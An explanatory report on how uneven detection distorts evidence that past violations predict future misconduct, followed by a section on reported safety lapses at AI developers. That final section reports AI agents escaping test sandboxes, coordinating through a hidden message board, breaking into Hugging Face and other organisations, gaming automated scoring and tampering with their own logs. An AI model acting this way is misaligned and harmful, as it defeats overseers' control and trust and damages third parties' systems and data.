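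The rate of violations in official data depends on both behaviour and detection:

**observed rate = true rate × chance of detection**

Suppose 10% of firms commit a serious violation each year, whether or not they have a record. Investigators catch 40% of the violations at firms with a record, which they inspect more often, and 20% of those at other firms. The observed rates are 4% and 2%, so a record seems to double the risk even though both groups commit serious violations at the same rate.

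The true relative risk is the observed one divided by the ratio of the two detection rates. In this example, that is 2 divided by 2, or 1. If a study reports a relative risk of 2.2, closer scrutiny can explain the whole link only if investigators are 2.2 times as likely to catch a violation at a firm with a record as at a firm without one. If they are 1.5 times as likely, the true relative risk is still about 1.5.

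Closer scrutiny can explain only a limited difference between firms, because investigators can't catch more than 100% of violations. If they catch a third of the violations at firms without a record, extra scrutiny can at most triple that share at firms with one. An observed relative risk of 5 would then have to reflect some real difference in behaviour.

Regulators sometimes create unequal detection on purpose. In a 1988 model by the economist Winston Harrington, a regulator moves firms between two groups based on their past compliance. It inspects the two groups at different rates and fines them different amounts.

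### How uneven detection can hide a real link

Closely watched firms have more reason to obey the rules. Suppose firms with a record would offend at a rate of 20% if left alone, but scrutiny cuts that to 10%, the same rate as other firms. Their records would no longer predict worse behaviour, but their rate may return to 20% once scrutiny eases.

This effect may be weaker than theory suggests. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested Harrington's model in a laboratory and found that participants changed their behaviour less sharply than the model predicts. *The Impact of Inspections on Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) suggests reasons inspections might do little to reduce a plant's pollution in the long run, such as low penalties and inspectors who miss the worst violations.

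Offenders may also learn to hide their violations. Suppose 20% of firms with a record offend again, while 10% of other firms offend, but the firms with a record learned from their first case what investigators look for. If investigators catch only 10% of their violations, compared with 20% of other firms' violations, the observed rate is 2% in both groups.

Researchers also count offenders whom nobody has caught as clean, which makes the link look weaker than it is. Suppose 300 of 1,000 firms habitually break rules and have a 30% chance of a serious violation in the next five years, while the other 700 have a 5% chance. If inspectors had caught all 300, the relative risk would be 6. If they had caught only 100, the other 200 would raise the apparently clean group's rate to almost 11%, and the relative risk would fall to 2.8.

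### How much corporate fraud goes unseen?

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the share of fraud that goes undetected by studying the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies when the scandal at its client Enron broke in late 2001. These companies had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar scandals at other companies.

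The study compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. It counts only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The extra scrutiny could not have deterred this misconduct, because it had already begun.

Dyck and colleagues assume that Andersen's clients had been no more likely than other companies to commit fraud, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of their fraud. Under these assumptions, the share of fraud detected in normal conditions is the rate of detected fraud at other companies divided by the rate at former Andersen clients. The counts in this table are derived from the study's totals and ratios.

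| Sign of misconduct | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| SEC enforcement release | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |
| Restatement, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Shareholder class action | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |

Good evidence supports the assumption that Andersen's clients were no worse than others. Between 1998 and 2000, they did not score significantly worse on any of eight measures of fraud or fraud risk. The gap in discovered misconduct also largely disappeared between 2004 and 2006, as would be expected if temporary scrutiny had caused it.

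The assumption that scrutiny exposed everything is too strong. By one estimate, about a quarter of the companies that changed audit firms kept the same audit partner, who had moved with them. If the new auditors missed some misconduct, the true detection rates are lower than those in the table. Dyck and colleagues put most trust in the measures of misconduct that auditors are best placed to uncover, which give a combined detection rate of 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). They estimate that about 10% of large US companies commit securities fraud in an average year, although their cases are allegations that companies settled out of court.

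At those rates, some of the firms counted as clean in a matched sample are almost certainly committing fraud. Of every 100 large companies, about ten would be committing fraud and three of those would get caught, leaving seven undetected among the other 97. In Davidson and colleagues' study of executives' legal records, about seven or eight of the 109 matched firms would be undetected frauds. Counting them as clean probably makes the link between executives' convictions and fraud look weaker than it is. But if executives without convictions are better at avoiding detection, the link would look stronger than it is.

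Andersen's former clients are also a real case of the problem in the first example. They seem to have been about as honest as other companies, yet they looked two to three times as prone to misconduct once people started searching for it. Scrutiny alone can therefore produce differences as large as many of those in research on past violations. But few minor violations attract nearly as much suspicion as Andersen's clients faced after Enron.

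### Can a model separate offending from getting caught?

Researchers rarely have an event as useful as Andersen's collapse, so some use a statistical model with two equations. One estimates the chance that a company commits fraud, and the other the chance that somebody detects the fraud. But the data contain only the product of the two. If regulators catch 2% of a certain kind of company committing fraud, perhaps 4% commit it and half of those get caught, or perhaps 20% commit it and a tenth of those get caught.

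To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need something that affects detection but not the decision to commit fraud. They use later events that managers could not have foreseen, such as an unexpected wave of lawsuits in the industry or a sudden fall in the share price. If more old frauds are discovered after such an event, better detection must be the reason, because the managers had already decided to commit them.

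In *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*, Wang, Winton and Yu (2010) developed this approach to study companies going public. They found that fraud became more common as investors grew more optimistic about an industry, but less common when investors were extremely optimistic. In the Carlson School of Management's *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism*, Winton explains that companies have no need to commit fraud when investors are that enthusiastic.

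Estimating offending and detection separately can reverse a conclusion. *Cheating in China* (Li, Makaew and Winton) found that China's securities regulator took less action over misreporting at companies based in the birth city of the regulator's chair or vice-chair. The two-equation model suggests that these companies misreported more but were much less likely to get caught, whereas a simple comparison would make them look more honest. *Securities Fraud* (Wang, 2005) points out that opposite effects on offending and detection can also cancel out, so that an important factor seems not to matter.

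Researchers could include a company's past violations in both the fraud and detection equations to test whether a bad record goes with more fraud or only with more detection. The answer would depend on the model's assumptions, some of which are doubtful. For example, the assumption that a falling share price affects only detection may be wrong, because a fraud that is starting to unravel can cause the fall.

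*A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct* (Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou, 2014) shows how little the data can establish without such assumptions. If the SEC catches 2% of a certain kind of company cheating, the true share that cheat could be anywhere from 2% to 100%, depending on whether the SEC catches all of them or only one in 50. Researchers can't narrow the range by studying companies known to be honest, because nobody has confirmed that any company is.

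Hahn and colleagues also criticise a 2013 version of the two-equation model, which assumes that the SEC never accuses an innocent company but estimates cheating with a formula that allows for such mistakes. They call the result "somewhat arbitrary". In a simulation where that model was correct, it gave much more accurate answers than their own method, but researchers using real data can't know whether it is correct. With Hahn and colleagues' method, researchers state what they believe about detection, then see how much the results change under different beliefs.

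### Inspectors and the worst polluters

Simpson, Garner and Gibbs (2007), in *Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law?*, studied US companies with Clean Water Act permits, which limit what each facility can discharge into water. They found that regulators inspected and sanctioned the companies with the worst records more often, but this had little effect on whether those companies offended again.

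Companies that received a sanction tended to have more violations in the next quarter, but this link mostly disappeared when the researchers adjusted for earlier violations and company characteristics and looked two quarters ahead. The researchers doubted that sanctions made companies worse, since a company would have to neglect its pollution controls deliberately while knowing that it had to report the results.

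When Simpson and colleagues counted court cases as sanctions, the link returned for some kinds of pollution. They think this is because regulators take the worst violators to court, and they acknowledge that their models do not fully correct for it. If adjusting for a company's past violations does not remove the effect of targeting in this study, similar adjustments may also fail in others.

The same data contain better evidence that violations persist. Each additional violation in one quarter was associated with about 0.65 more violations in the next, and adjusting for the number of facilities a company owned barely changed this estimate. Extra inspections can't easily explain the pattern, because most of the data came from the companies' own monthly measurements, which they had to report whether or not an inspector visited.

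As with near misses in mines, though, self-reporting can make an honest company look worse than one that conceals its problems. Comparisons between AI developers that disclose different amounts have the same weakness.

### Why random inspections help

If a regulator chooses which firms to inspect by lottery, firms with a record are no more likely to be inspected than firms without one. Suppose 10% of firms in each group are breaking a rule, and inspectors visit a random 30% of each group and find every violation there. The observed violation rate is 3% in both groups, which correctly shows that a record doesn't predict violations in this case. If the observed rates differ, the firms' behaviour must differ too.

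Even with a lottery, inspectors may notice more in some places than in others. *A Tale of Repetition*, a study of Florida restaurants from 2003 to 2010, found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than those who had been there before. After adjusting for how strict each inspector was, the gap was 13% to 18%. Restaurants seem to learn what a particular inspector cares about, and inspectors seem to pay less attention on later visits.

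Repeat visits can make an offender seem to improve when it hasn't. This may partly explain why OSHA's second inspections of manufacturing plants found only about half as many violations as its first. Advance notice can have a similar effect. Simpson and colleagues note that water inspectors generally tell facilities when they are coming, which gives managers time to make quick fixes.

Little of the evidence on repeat violations comes from random inspections. Raghunandan's study of wage theft comes closest, because the Labor Department describes most of its wage investigations as random audits. The way the department chooses which companies to investigate therefore probably doesn't explain the study's finding that pressure to meet profit forecasts was linked to wage theft mainly at companies that had recently broken other rules.

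OSHA's planned inspections are also less likely to reflect closer scrutiny of known offenders than inspections that follow a complaint, but the study of repeat safety violations did not compare plants with and without past violations. The ideal study would compare the two groups using random, unannounced visits by new inspectors.

### Which findings are most exposed?

For each finding, the table shows how many times more likely offenses by people or firms with a record would have to be detected, compared with offenses by those without one, for detection alone to explain the result. The exposure ratings also reflect how likely such a difference is.

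| Finding | Detection ratio needed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| More fraud under chief executives with legal records | 2.2 | Moderate |
| SEC more likely to name executives with records at fraud firms | 1.25 to 1.42 | Moderate |
| More SEC enforcement at firms with very bad regulatory records | 2.1 | High |
| More new misconduct by financial advisers with records | 6 to 7 | Fairly low |
| More misconduct by advisers who join colleagues with records | 1.38 | Moderate |
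| More violations of other safety rules at firms with past citations | 1.03 for each past violation | Very high |
| More deaths at mines with earlier near misses | 1.02 to 1.03 for each near miss | Low |

The SEC probably didn't pick its targets by looking up speeding convictions, because Davidson and colleagues needed private investigators to find them. Executives with records might still attract attention for other reasons, but press coverage explained little of the link. Closer scrutiny of their firms should also have exposed more unintentional accounting errors, but Davidson and colleagues found no clear increase in their small sample.

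Davidson and colleagues compared chief executives and finance directors at 75 fraud firms, and they consider this their most compelling test of whether executives with records are more inclined to commit fraud. The comparison removes one source of bias, because the SEC had already discovered all 75 frauds. But SEC lawyers who learn of an executive's convictions during an investigation may find that person easier to blame or less believable as a witness. Even a modest tendency to do so could produce the whole difference they found.

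Closer scrutiny could more easily explain the link Kedia and colleagues found between regulatory violations and false accounts, because a firm's violations are often public. A few SEC officials told them anonymously that the agency relied mainly on whistleblowers' tips, not on a database of violations. This makes it less likely that the SEC deliberately targeted known offenders, but the whistleblowers may know about the violations.

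*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that detection depended on employees, the media and industry regulators rather than on the obvious candidates, such as investors, auditors and the SEC. Industry regulators know which firms break their rules, and employees who are angry about unsafe conditions may be quicker to report false accounts. Tips could therefore lead the SEC to the same firms that a database would.

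Kedia and colleagues found a similar link with restatements and class actions, so one agency's enforcement habits can't explain the whole link. Still, a firm that is often in trouble may draw closer scrutiny from auditors and shareholders' lawyers as well as regulators.

Fan and colleagues' finding about violations of other safety rules is the easiest to explain by closer scrutiny, because OSHA's follow-up visits to known violators would have to raise detection only slightly to produce a 3% difference.

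Closer scrutiny is a much weaker explanation for the link among financial advisers. Scrutiny roughly tripled the chance of detection for restatements at Andersen's former clients. Even if a record did the same for advisers, those with records would still offend at least twice as often as others. Complaints that arbitrators had deleted also predicted new allegations, even though customers could no longer see those complaints.

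The evidence that misconduct spreads between advisers is weaker, because supervisors might watch a branch with known offenders more closely and so catch 38% more of the misconduct there. Comparing advisers within the same firm does not rule this out. However, extra supervision would not easily explain why the effect seemed stronger among similar colleagues.

Detection matters least for deaths in mines, because an operator can hardly hide them. But the earlier near misses enter the data only if someone reports them.

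## How well does a minor record identify future serious offenders?

Closer scrutiny of known offenders probably doesn't fully explain the link between past and future violations. But even a strong link can be a poor guide to what one person or firm will do, because serious violations are rare and most people with a minor record never commit one.

### From an association to a forecast

The likelihood ratio is how much more common a warning sign is among later offenders than among others. Suppose a share *p* of chief executives will preside over a fraud. A share *a* of that group has a legal record, and so does a share *b* of everyone else. Among *N* chief executives, *Npa* have a record and a fraud ahead, while *N*(1 − *p*)*b* have a record and no fraud ahead. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of fraud for a chief executive with a record:

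**new odds = p/(1 − p) × a/b = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

In Davidson and colleagues' matched sample, about 20% of chief executives at fraud firms had a record, compared with about 4.6% at the other firms, a likelihood ratio of about 4.4. If 1% of all chief executives will preside over a fraud, the prior odds are 1 to 99. A record raises the odds to 4.4 to 99, a probability of about 4.3%. About 96 of every 100 chief executives flagged for having a record would be false alarms.

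A clean record is even less informative. About 80% of chief executives at fraud firms had a clean record, compared with 95% at other firms. That is a likelihood ratio of 0.84, so a clean record lowers a 1% risk only to 0.84%.

The table applies the same figures to 10,000 chief executives, with two different base rates.

| | 1% will preside over fraud | 10% will preside over fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Record, fraud ahead | 20 | 202 |
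| Record, no fraud ahead | 454 | 413 |
| No record, fraud ahead | 80 | 798 |
| Risk for those with a record | 4.3% | 33% |
| Risk for those without one | 0.84% | 8.5% |

The record is much more useful at the higher base rate, although two in three flags are still wrong. That rate matches Dyck and colleagues' estimate for large US companies, but their estimate includes undetected fraud, whereas the likelihood ratio comes only from frauds that the SEC caught.

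Researchers can estimate the likelihood ratio from a matched sample, though not the base rate, because they calculate the share of executives with a record separately for each group. The estimate is imprecise because only five chief executives at the matched firms had a record. A conventional 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 11, so a record might raise a 1% risk to anywhere from 1.7% to 10%.

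The matched firms may also have had unusually few chief executives with records. In the larger comparison group that Davidson and colleagues used to study accounting errors, 7% of chief executives had records. Using that figure lowers the likelihood ratio to 2.9 and the risk for a chief executive with a record to 2.8%.

These calculations also include serious convictions. For traffic convictions alone, the likelihood ratio is only 2 (ten chief executives against five). Such a record raises a 1% risk to 2%, so 98 of 100 flags would be false alarms.

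### Do accounting models do better?

Several weak signs can together be strong evidence. If they are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so three signs with a ratio of 4.4 each would raise a 1% risk to 46%. Real warning signs usually overlap, because the same pressure or carelessness can produce several of them.

*Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* (Dechow, Ge and colleagues, 2011) combined seven measures from companies' accounts into an "F-score", including growth in customers' unpaid bills, changes in profitability and whether the company had issued shares or debt. The SEC had identified misstatements in 494 of 133,461 firm-years, a base rate of 0.37%. The F-score is the estimated probability that a company's accounts are misstated, divided by this base rate. Enron's accounts for 2000 scored 2.76, but their estimated probability of misstatement was still only about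 1%.

The table compares two F-score cutoffs with a chief executive's legal record. To make them comparable, the last column assumes a base rate of 0.37% for all three.

| Warning sign | Offenders flagged | Others flagged | Likelihood ratio | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-score above 1 | 68.6% | 36.3% | 1.9 | 0.7% |
| F-score above 2.45 | 18.8% | 5.0% | 3.8 | 1.4% |
| Chief executive has a record | 20% | 4.6% | 4.4 | 1.6% |

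A criminal record check looks about as informative as the stricter F-score cutoff, but the evidence for it comes from far fewer cases. The F-score is mainly meant to find misstatements in the current accounts, whereas the convictions came before the fraud. Still, misstating companies already averaged an F-score of about 1.5 in the three years before the misstatement, compared with 1.9 during it.

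The F-score doesn't use past violations, so its results can't show how much they would improve its predictions. If the F-score and a chief executive's record were independent signs of risk, a company with an F-score above 2.45 and a chief executive with a record would have a risk of about 5.8%, compared with 1.4% based on the F-score alone. If the record consisted only of traffic convictions, the risk would be about 2.7%. The true gain is probably a little smaller, because Davidson and colleagues found a weak correlation between the F-score and having a record.

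A company's regulatory record may also help with prediction. Miller (2024), in *Non-financial Corporate Misconduct and Earnings Restatements*, matched companies that had received regulatory penalties with similar ones that had not. The penalised companies were more likely to restate their accounts in later years, and larger penalties were associated with higher risk. Miller calls penalties an important leading indicator. But in Kedia and colleagues' study, even companies with a very bad record had less than a 1% chance of SEC enforcement in a given year, so more than 99% of flags based on that record alone would be false alarms.

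### Do the models work on new data?

A model may seem accurate because it fits quirks in the data used to build it. Researchers therefore need to test it on other data, preferably from later years.

In 2020, Bao, Ke and colleagues published a machine-learning model that seemed to pass such a test. The model uses only 28 items of financial data, though they acknowledge in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (2020) that useful non-financial predictors of fraud exist. For each year from 2003 to 2008, they trained the model on data from at least two years earlier and flagged the 1% of companies with the highest scores. They reported that 4.5% of the flags were right, compared with 2.6% for a simpler model.

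Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, found a flaw in the test. Many frauds last several years, so a model trained on the early years of a fraud may recognise the company later without having learned to recognise fraud in general. Bao and colleagues had tried to prevent this by relabelling the early years as honest, but this failed in 17 of the 413 cases because they had split one fraud into two with different identification numbers.

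One of these cases involved Delphi, a car-parts maker whose fraud ran from 2000 to 2004. The SEC didn't announce its case until 2006, so nobody using the model in 2003 could have trained it on Delphi's fraud. When Walker restored the original identification numbers, the share of correct flags fell to 2.5%, slightly below the simpler model's.

Bao, Ke and colleagues defended their approach in *A Response to “Critique of an Article on Machine Learning”* but later published a correction. According to a passage quoted in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report* (2023), about 10% of the frauds that spanned the training and test periods had escaped the safeguard. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, points out that the corrected model found 10 frauds and the older one found 8. The corrected model was 7.7% better on one measure of accuracy but 13.2% worse on another, and Gow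 concludes that the correction overturned the main result.

Researchers who use past violations to predict later ones must count only the past violations that had been discovered by the time of the prediction. A violation from 2001 is no use as a warning in 2003 if nobody discovers it until 2006.

A model that predicts SEC cases could also become less accurate when enforcement changes, even if companies behave as before. Bao and colleagues ended their test period in 2008 because regulators pursued fewer accounting frauds from about 2009.

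*Prevention is Better than Cure*, a 2024 manuscript, reports much better results. Its model looks for small accounting adjustments that may be legal at first but grow over time. In many data sets, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Human adjustments tend to disturb this pattern, so the model flags companies whose figures keep moving further from it. It flagged HP in late 2010, about four years before the company began overstating its revenue.

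On data held back from building the model, it flagged 91% of misreporting companies a year in advance, and 36% of all its flags were right, down from 61% on the data used to build it. The 36% is far higher than the F-score's 1.4% partly because misreporting was common in the test, where the manuscript's figures imply a base rate of about 16%. That rate is high partly because the manuscript counts restatements and class actions as well as SEC cases. The model also wrongly flagged 30% of the other companies, so its likelihood ratio is only about 3. With a base rate of 1%, about 3% of its flags would be right.

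Other kinds of data may help. *Using machine learning to detect misstatements* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues) found that accounting figures don't detect misstatements well on their own. *Predicting Material Misstatements Using Machine Learning* (Parker, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combined financial data with information about audits and other features. Its model forecast misstatements one and two years ahead and, on data not used for training, outperformed the models it was compared with.

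One of the most useful predictors was the interest and penalties a company expects to owe if the authorities reject its tax claims. This is close to a record of minor violations, although a company can lose a tax dispute without meaning to break any rule. The model forecasts unintentional errors as well as fraud, as Frost (2026) notes in a university article about the study.

### Predicting workplace injuries

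Forecasts are more accurate for workplace injuries, which are far more common than fraud. Johnson, Levine and Toffel's *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023) studied an OSHA programme that listed workplaces with high injury rates and randomly chose some for inspection. On average, an inspection reduced serious injuries by 2.4, or 9%, over the next five years.

The researchers trained a model on half of the workplaces in the lottery and tested it on the other half. Its predictions explained almost 70% of the variation in the number of serious injuries. Some of this accuracy probably comes from workplace size, since a factory with 2,000 workers will usually have more injuries than one with 50.

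Johnson and colleagues' predictors include a workplace's past injuries, size, industry and location, whether OSHA had inspected it before, and the average fines at other workplaces in the industry. They don't include the workplace's own violations or fines, so the results can't show whether past violations would improve the forecast.

Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where the model predicted inspections would prevent the most injuries. Inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have been nearly as effective. Workplace size may again explain part of the gain, because OSHA had ranked workplaces by injuries per worker, while the model predicted total injuries.

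The approach also worked on later data. The researchers trained their models on workplaces from 2001 to 2006, then used them to choose workplaces from OSHA's 2007 to 2010 lists. The estimated benefits were similar to those from models trained on the whole decade.

*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) warns that the workplaces with the worst records are not necessarily the most dangerous today. OSHA's 2008 list, for example, relied on injuries from 2006. A workplace with an unusually bad year might have returned to normal by the time an inspector arrived. Even if it was still dangerous, an inspection might have prevented more injuries elsewhere.

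### Whom to inspect and whom to punish

A forecast is accurate enough to act on if the odds of a serious violation are higher than the loss from a false alarm divided by the benefit of a correct one.

Suppose that catching a fraud early saves investors $5 million, and that examining an honest company costs $50,000. An examination is then worthwhile if the probability of fraud is above about 1%, so a chief executive's record that raises the risk to 4.3% easily justifies one. But if wrongly dismissing the chief executive would cost $5 million, the probability of fraud would have to exceed 50% to justify dismissal.

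A weak forecast can also help a regulator with a limited budget. If 1% of companies commit fraud, examining 100 companies at random would reach about one that did. Examining 100 companies whose chief executives have records would reach about four. But a regulator that examined only companies whose chief executives have records would miss 80% of the frauds.

Dechow and colleagues recommend their F-score as a "first-pass screen" for deciding which companies to investigate further. With a cutoff of 1, an auditor would investigate 143 companies for every misstatement found. If investigations always find the problem, this is worthwhile when missing a misstatement costs at least 143 times as much as an investigation. The researchers expected auditors to tolerate many false alarms because investors may sue an auditor who misses a misstatement.

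*The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst, 2021) compared seven fraud models and found that even the best produced more than 100 false alarms for every correct flag. All seven were too costly for auditors to use, because auditors may lose fees if they drop an honest client.

For investors, only the F-score with a high cutoff and the older M-Score were worth using. Newer models caught nearly twice as many frauds as the M-Score but produced many more false alarms. Beneish developed the M-Score, as the Kelley School of Business notes, so other researchers should check the comparison.

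Several models were worthwhile for regulators, who can open only a limited number of investigations, which limits false alarms. A wrongly suspected company also loses relatively little market value if a refused records request leads investors to infer that it is under investigation.

Safety inspections can also be useful when the prediction is wrong, because an inspector may find and fix hazards at a workplace that would never have had a fatal accident. Punishing someone for a wrongly predicted offence has no such benefit. If a board learns of a chief executive's speeding conviction, it could reasonably ask for a closer audit, which would do an honest executive little harm, but the conviction would not justify dismissal as a precaution against fraud.

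## Which lapses have AI developers been found or alleged to have committed?

AI developers have short records, and as of early December 2026 no court or regulator seems to have ruled on the main reported lapses. Most reports come from watchdog groups, which compare what a developer did with what it had promised, or from the developers themselves.

Developers make their main promises in safety frameworks, which explain how they will test their models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if a model reaches a set threshold. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has made some of these commitments compulsory. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow a framework if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic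 risk and the results. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, and must not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, but only the state's Attorney General can sue.

SB 53 lets developers write most of their own rules and change them later, as long as they publish any important change and their reasons within 30 days. For example, if a developer's framework forbids the release of any model that fails a certain test, the developer breaks its promise by releasing such a model while the rule is in force. If it drops the rule before the release, it has revised its promise instead.

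In the table, "minor" means the lapse did no known direct harm, and "grave" means AI models broke into other organisations' systems. A minor lapse can still matter a great deal, for instance if it leaves a dangerous ability untested.

| Event | Severity | Status | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI publishes its full framework six months late (2025) | Minor | Alleged | Midas Project, a watchdog |
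| xAI releases a model that exceeds its own limit on lying (2025) | Minor | Disputed | Midas Project |
| Google updates a model without publishing new risk tests (February 2026) | Minor | Disputed | Midas Project |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards (February 2026) | Minor | Disputed | Midas Project |
| OpenAI publishes no risk tiers for three models (June to September 2026) | Minor | Disputed | Midas Project |
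| Four developers weaken their pledges to pause (by June 2026) | Revision, not breach | Reported by a critic | Future of Life Institute |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations' systems (from April 2026) | Grave | Admitted | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July 2026) | Grave | Break-in admitted, legal fault alleged | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI discloses only some of its loss-of-control incidents (2026) | Unclear | Alleged | California's Attorney General |

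All five minor items come from the Midas Project, so they partly reflect where one group chose to look.

### Missing reports and safeguards

The xAI cases are the easiest to check. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article on the Midas Project's findings, reports that xAI missed its own deadline for a full safety framework by six months. The framework it published in August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

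The case against Google depends on an inference. In February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro, although some of that gap may come from the extra reasoning time. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model still applied, then that Google had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, which would mean the report was a week late.

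OpenAI and the Midas Project disagree about what OpenAI had promised to do for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it can also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

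OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to test for such independence, so it relied on indirect tests and expert judgement. Several outside critics, including the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear. OpenAI explained its reading in the safety report released with the model. If it had amended the framework first, the critics could have accused it of weakening its commitment but not of breaking it. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

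In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document to meet its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. In September, the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had since released three models (a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra) without publishing a tier for any of them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, confirms that the models' safety reports have no such tiers.

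OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under that framework and published the results. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, so those results leave out one of the four dangers. SB 53 separately requires a summary of the assessments that a developer makes under its legal framework, so OpenAI could not fully answer the complaint by arguing that its own legal framework requires it to assign tiers but not to publish them.

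### Weaker promises

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, grades developers twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic received the highest overall grade of the nine companies graded, a C+.

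The four companies revised their pledges, and the index does not show that any of them continued past a threshold while its old pledge was in force. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* also notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk, and that its seven reviewers include prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns. Those views matter more for the grades than for the finding about pledges, which readers can check by comparing the old and new versions of each framework.

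Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. A new version in February 2026 dropped that commitment. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not make such promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

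The old pledge was probably never enforceable under SB 53. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. Gallagher writes that this document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic could therefore comply fully with the framework while abandoning its most demanding voluntary promise.

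### Break-ins at other organisations

The most serious known incident began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, with reduced safeguards and supposedly no internet access. The agents found flaws in an internal service for downloading software, which they used to reach the internet and leave messages for each other. From 11 July they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

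OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but only for 7 to 13 July. The groups found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents spent most of their effort tricking the test's automated scoring system, and they tampered with the logs of their own actions. Hugging Face says the intruders accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

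OpenAI's lapse was poor containment and monitoring of its agents, which attacked Hugging Face without anyone at the company telling them to. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity crashed the download service. Security staff rebuilt it and the tests resumed, but the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, about eight weeks after the first signs.

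Two watchdog groups, Encode and the Midas Project, allege that OpenAI had also broken its own Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). They said the models seemed to have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which the framework requires certain safeguards before development can continue. OpenAI did not give any model that rating until Astra in September. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype.

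OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of them had led to break-ins at three organisations. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months, and the two organisations it could reach hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

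In the most serious case, a Claude model took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model uploaded malicious software to a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

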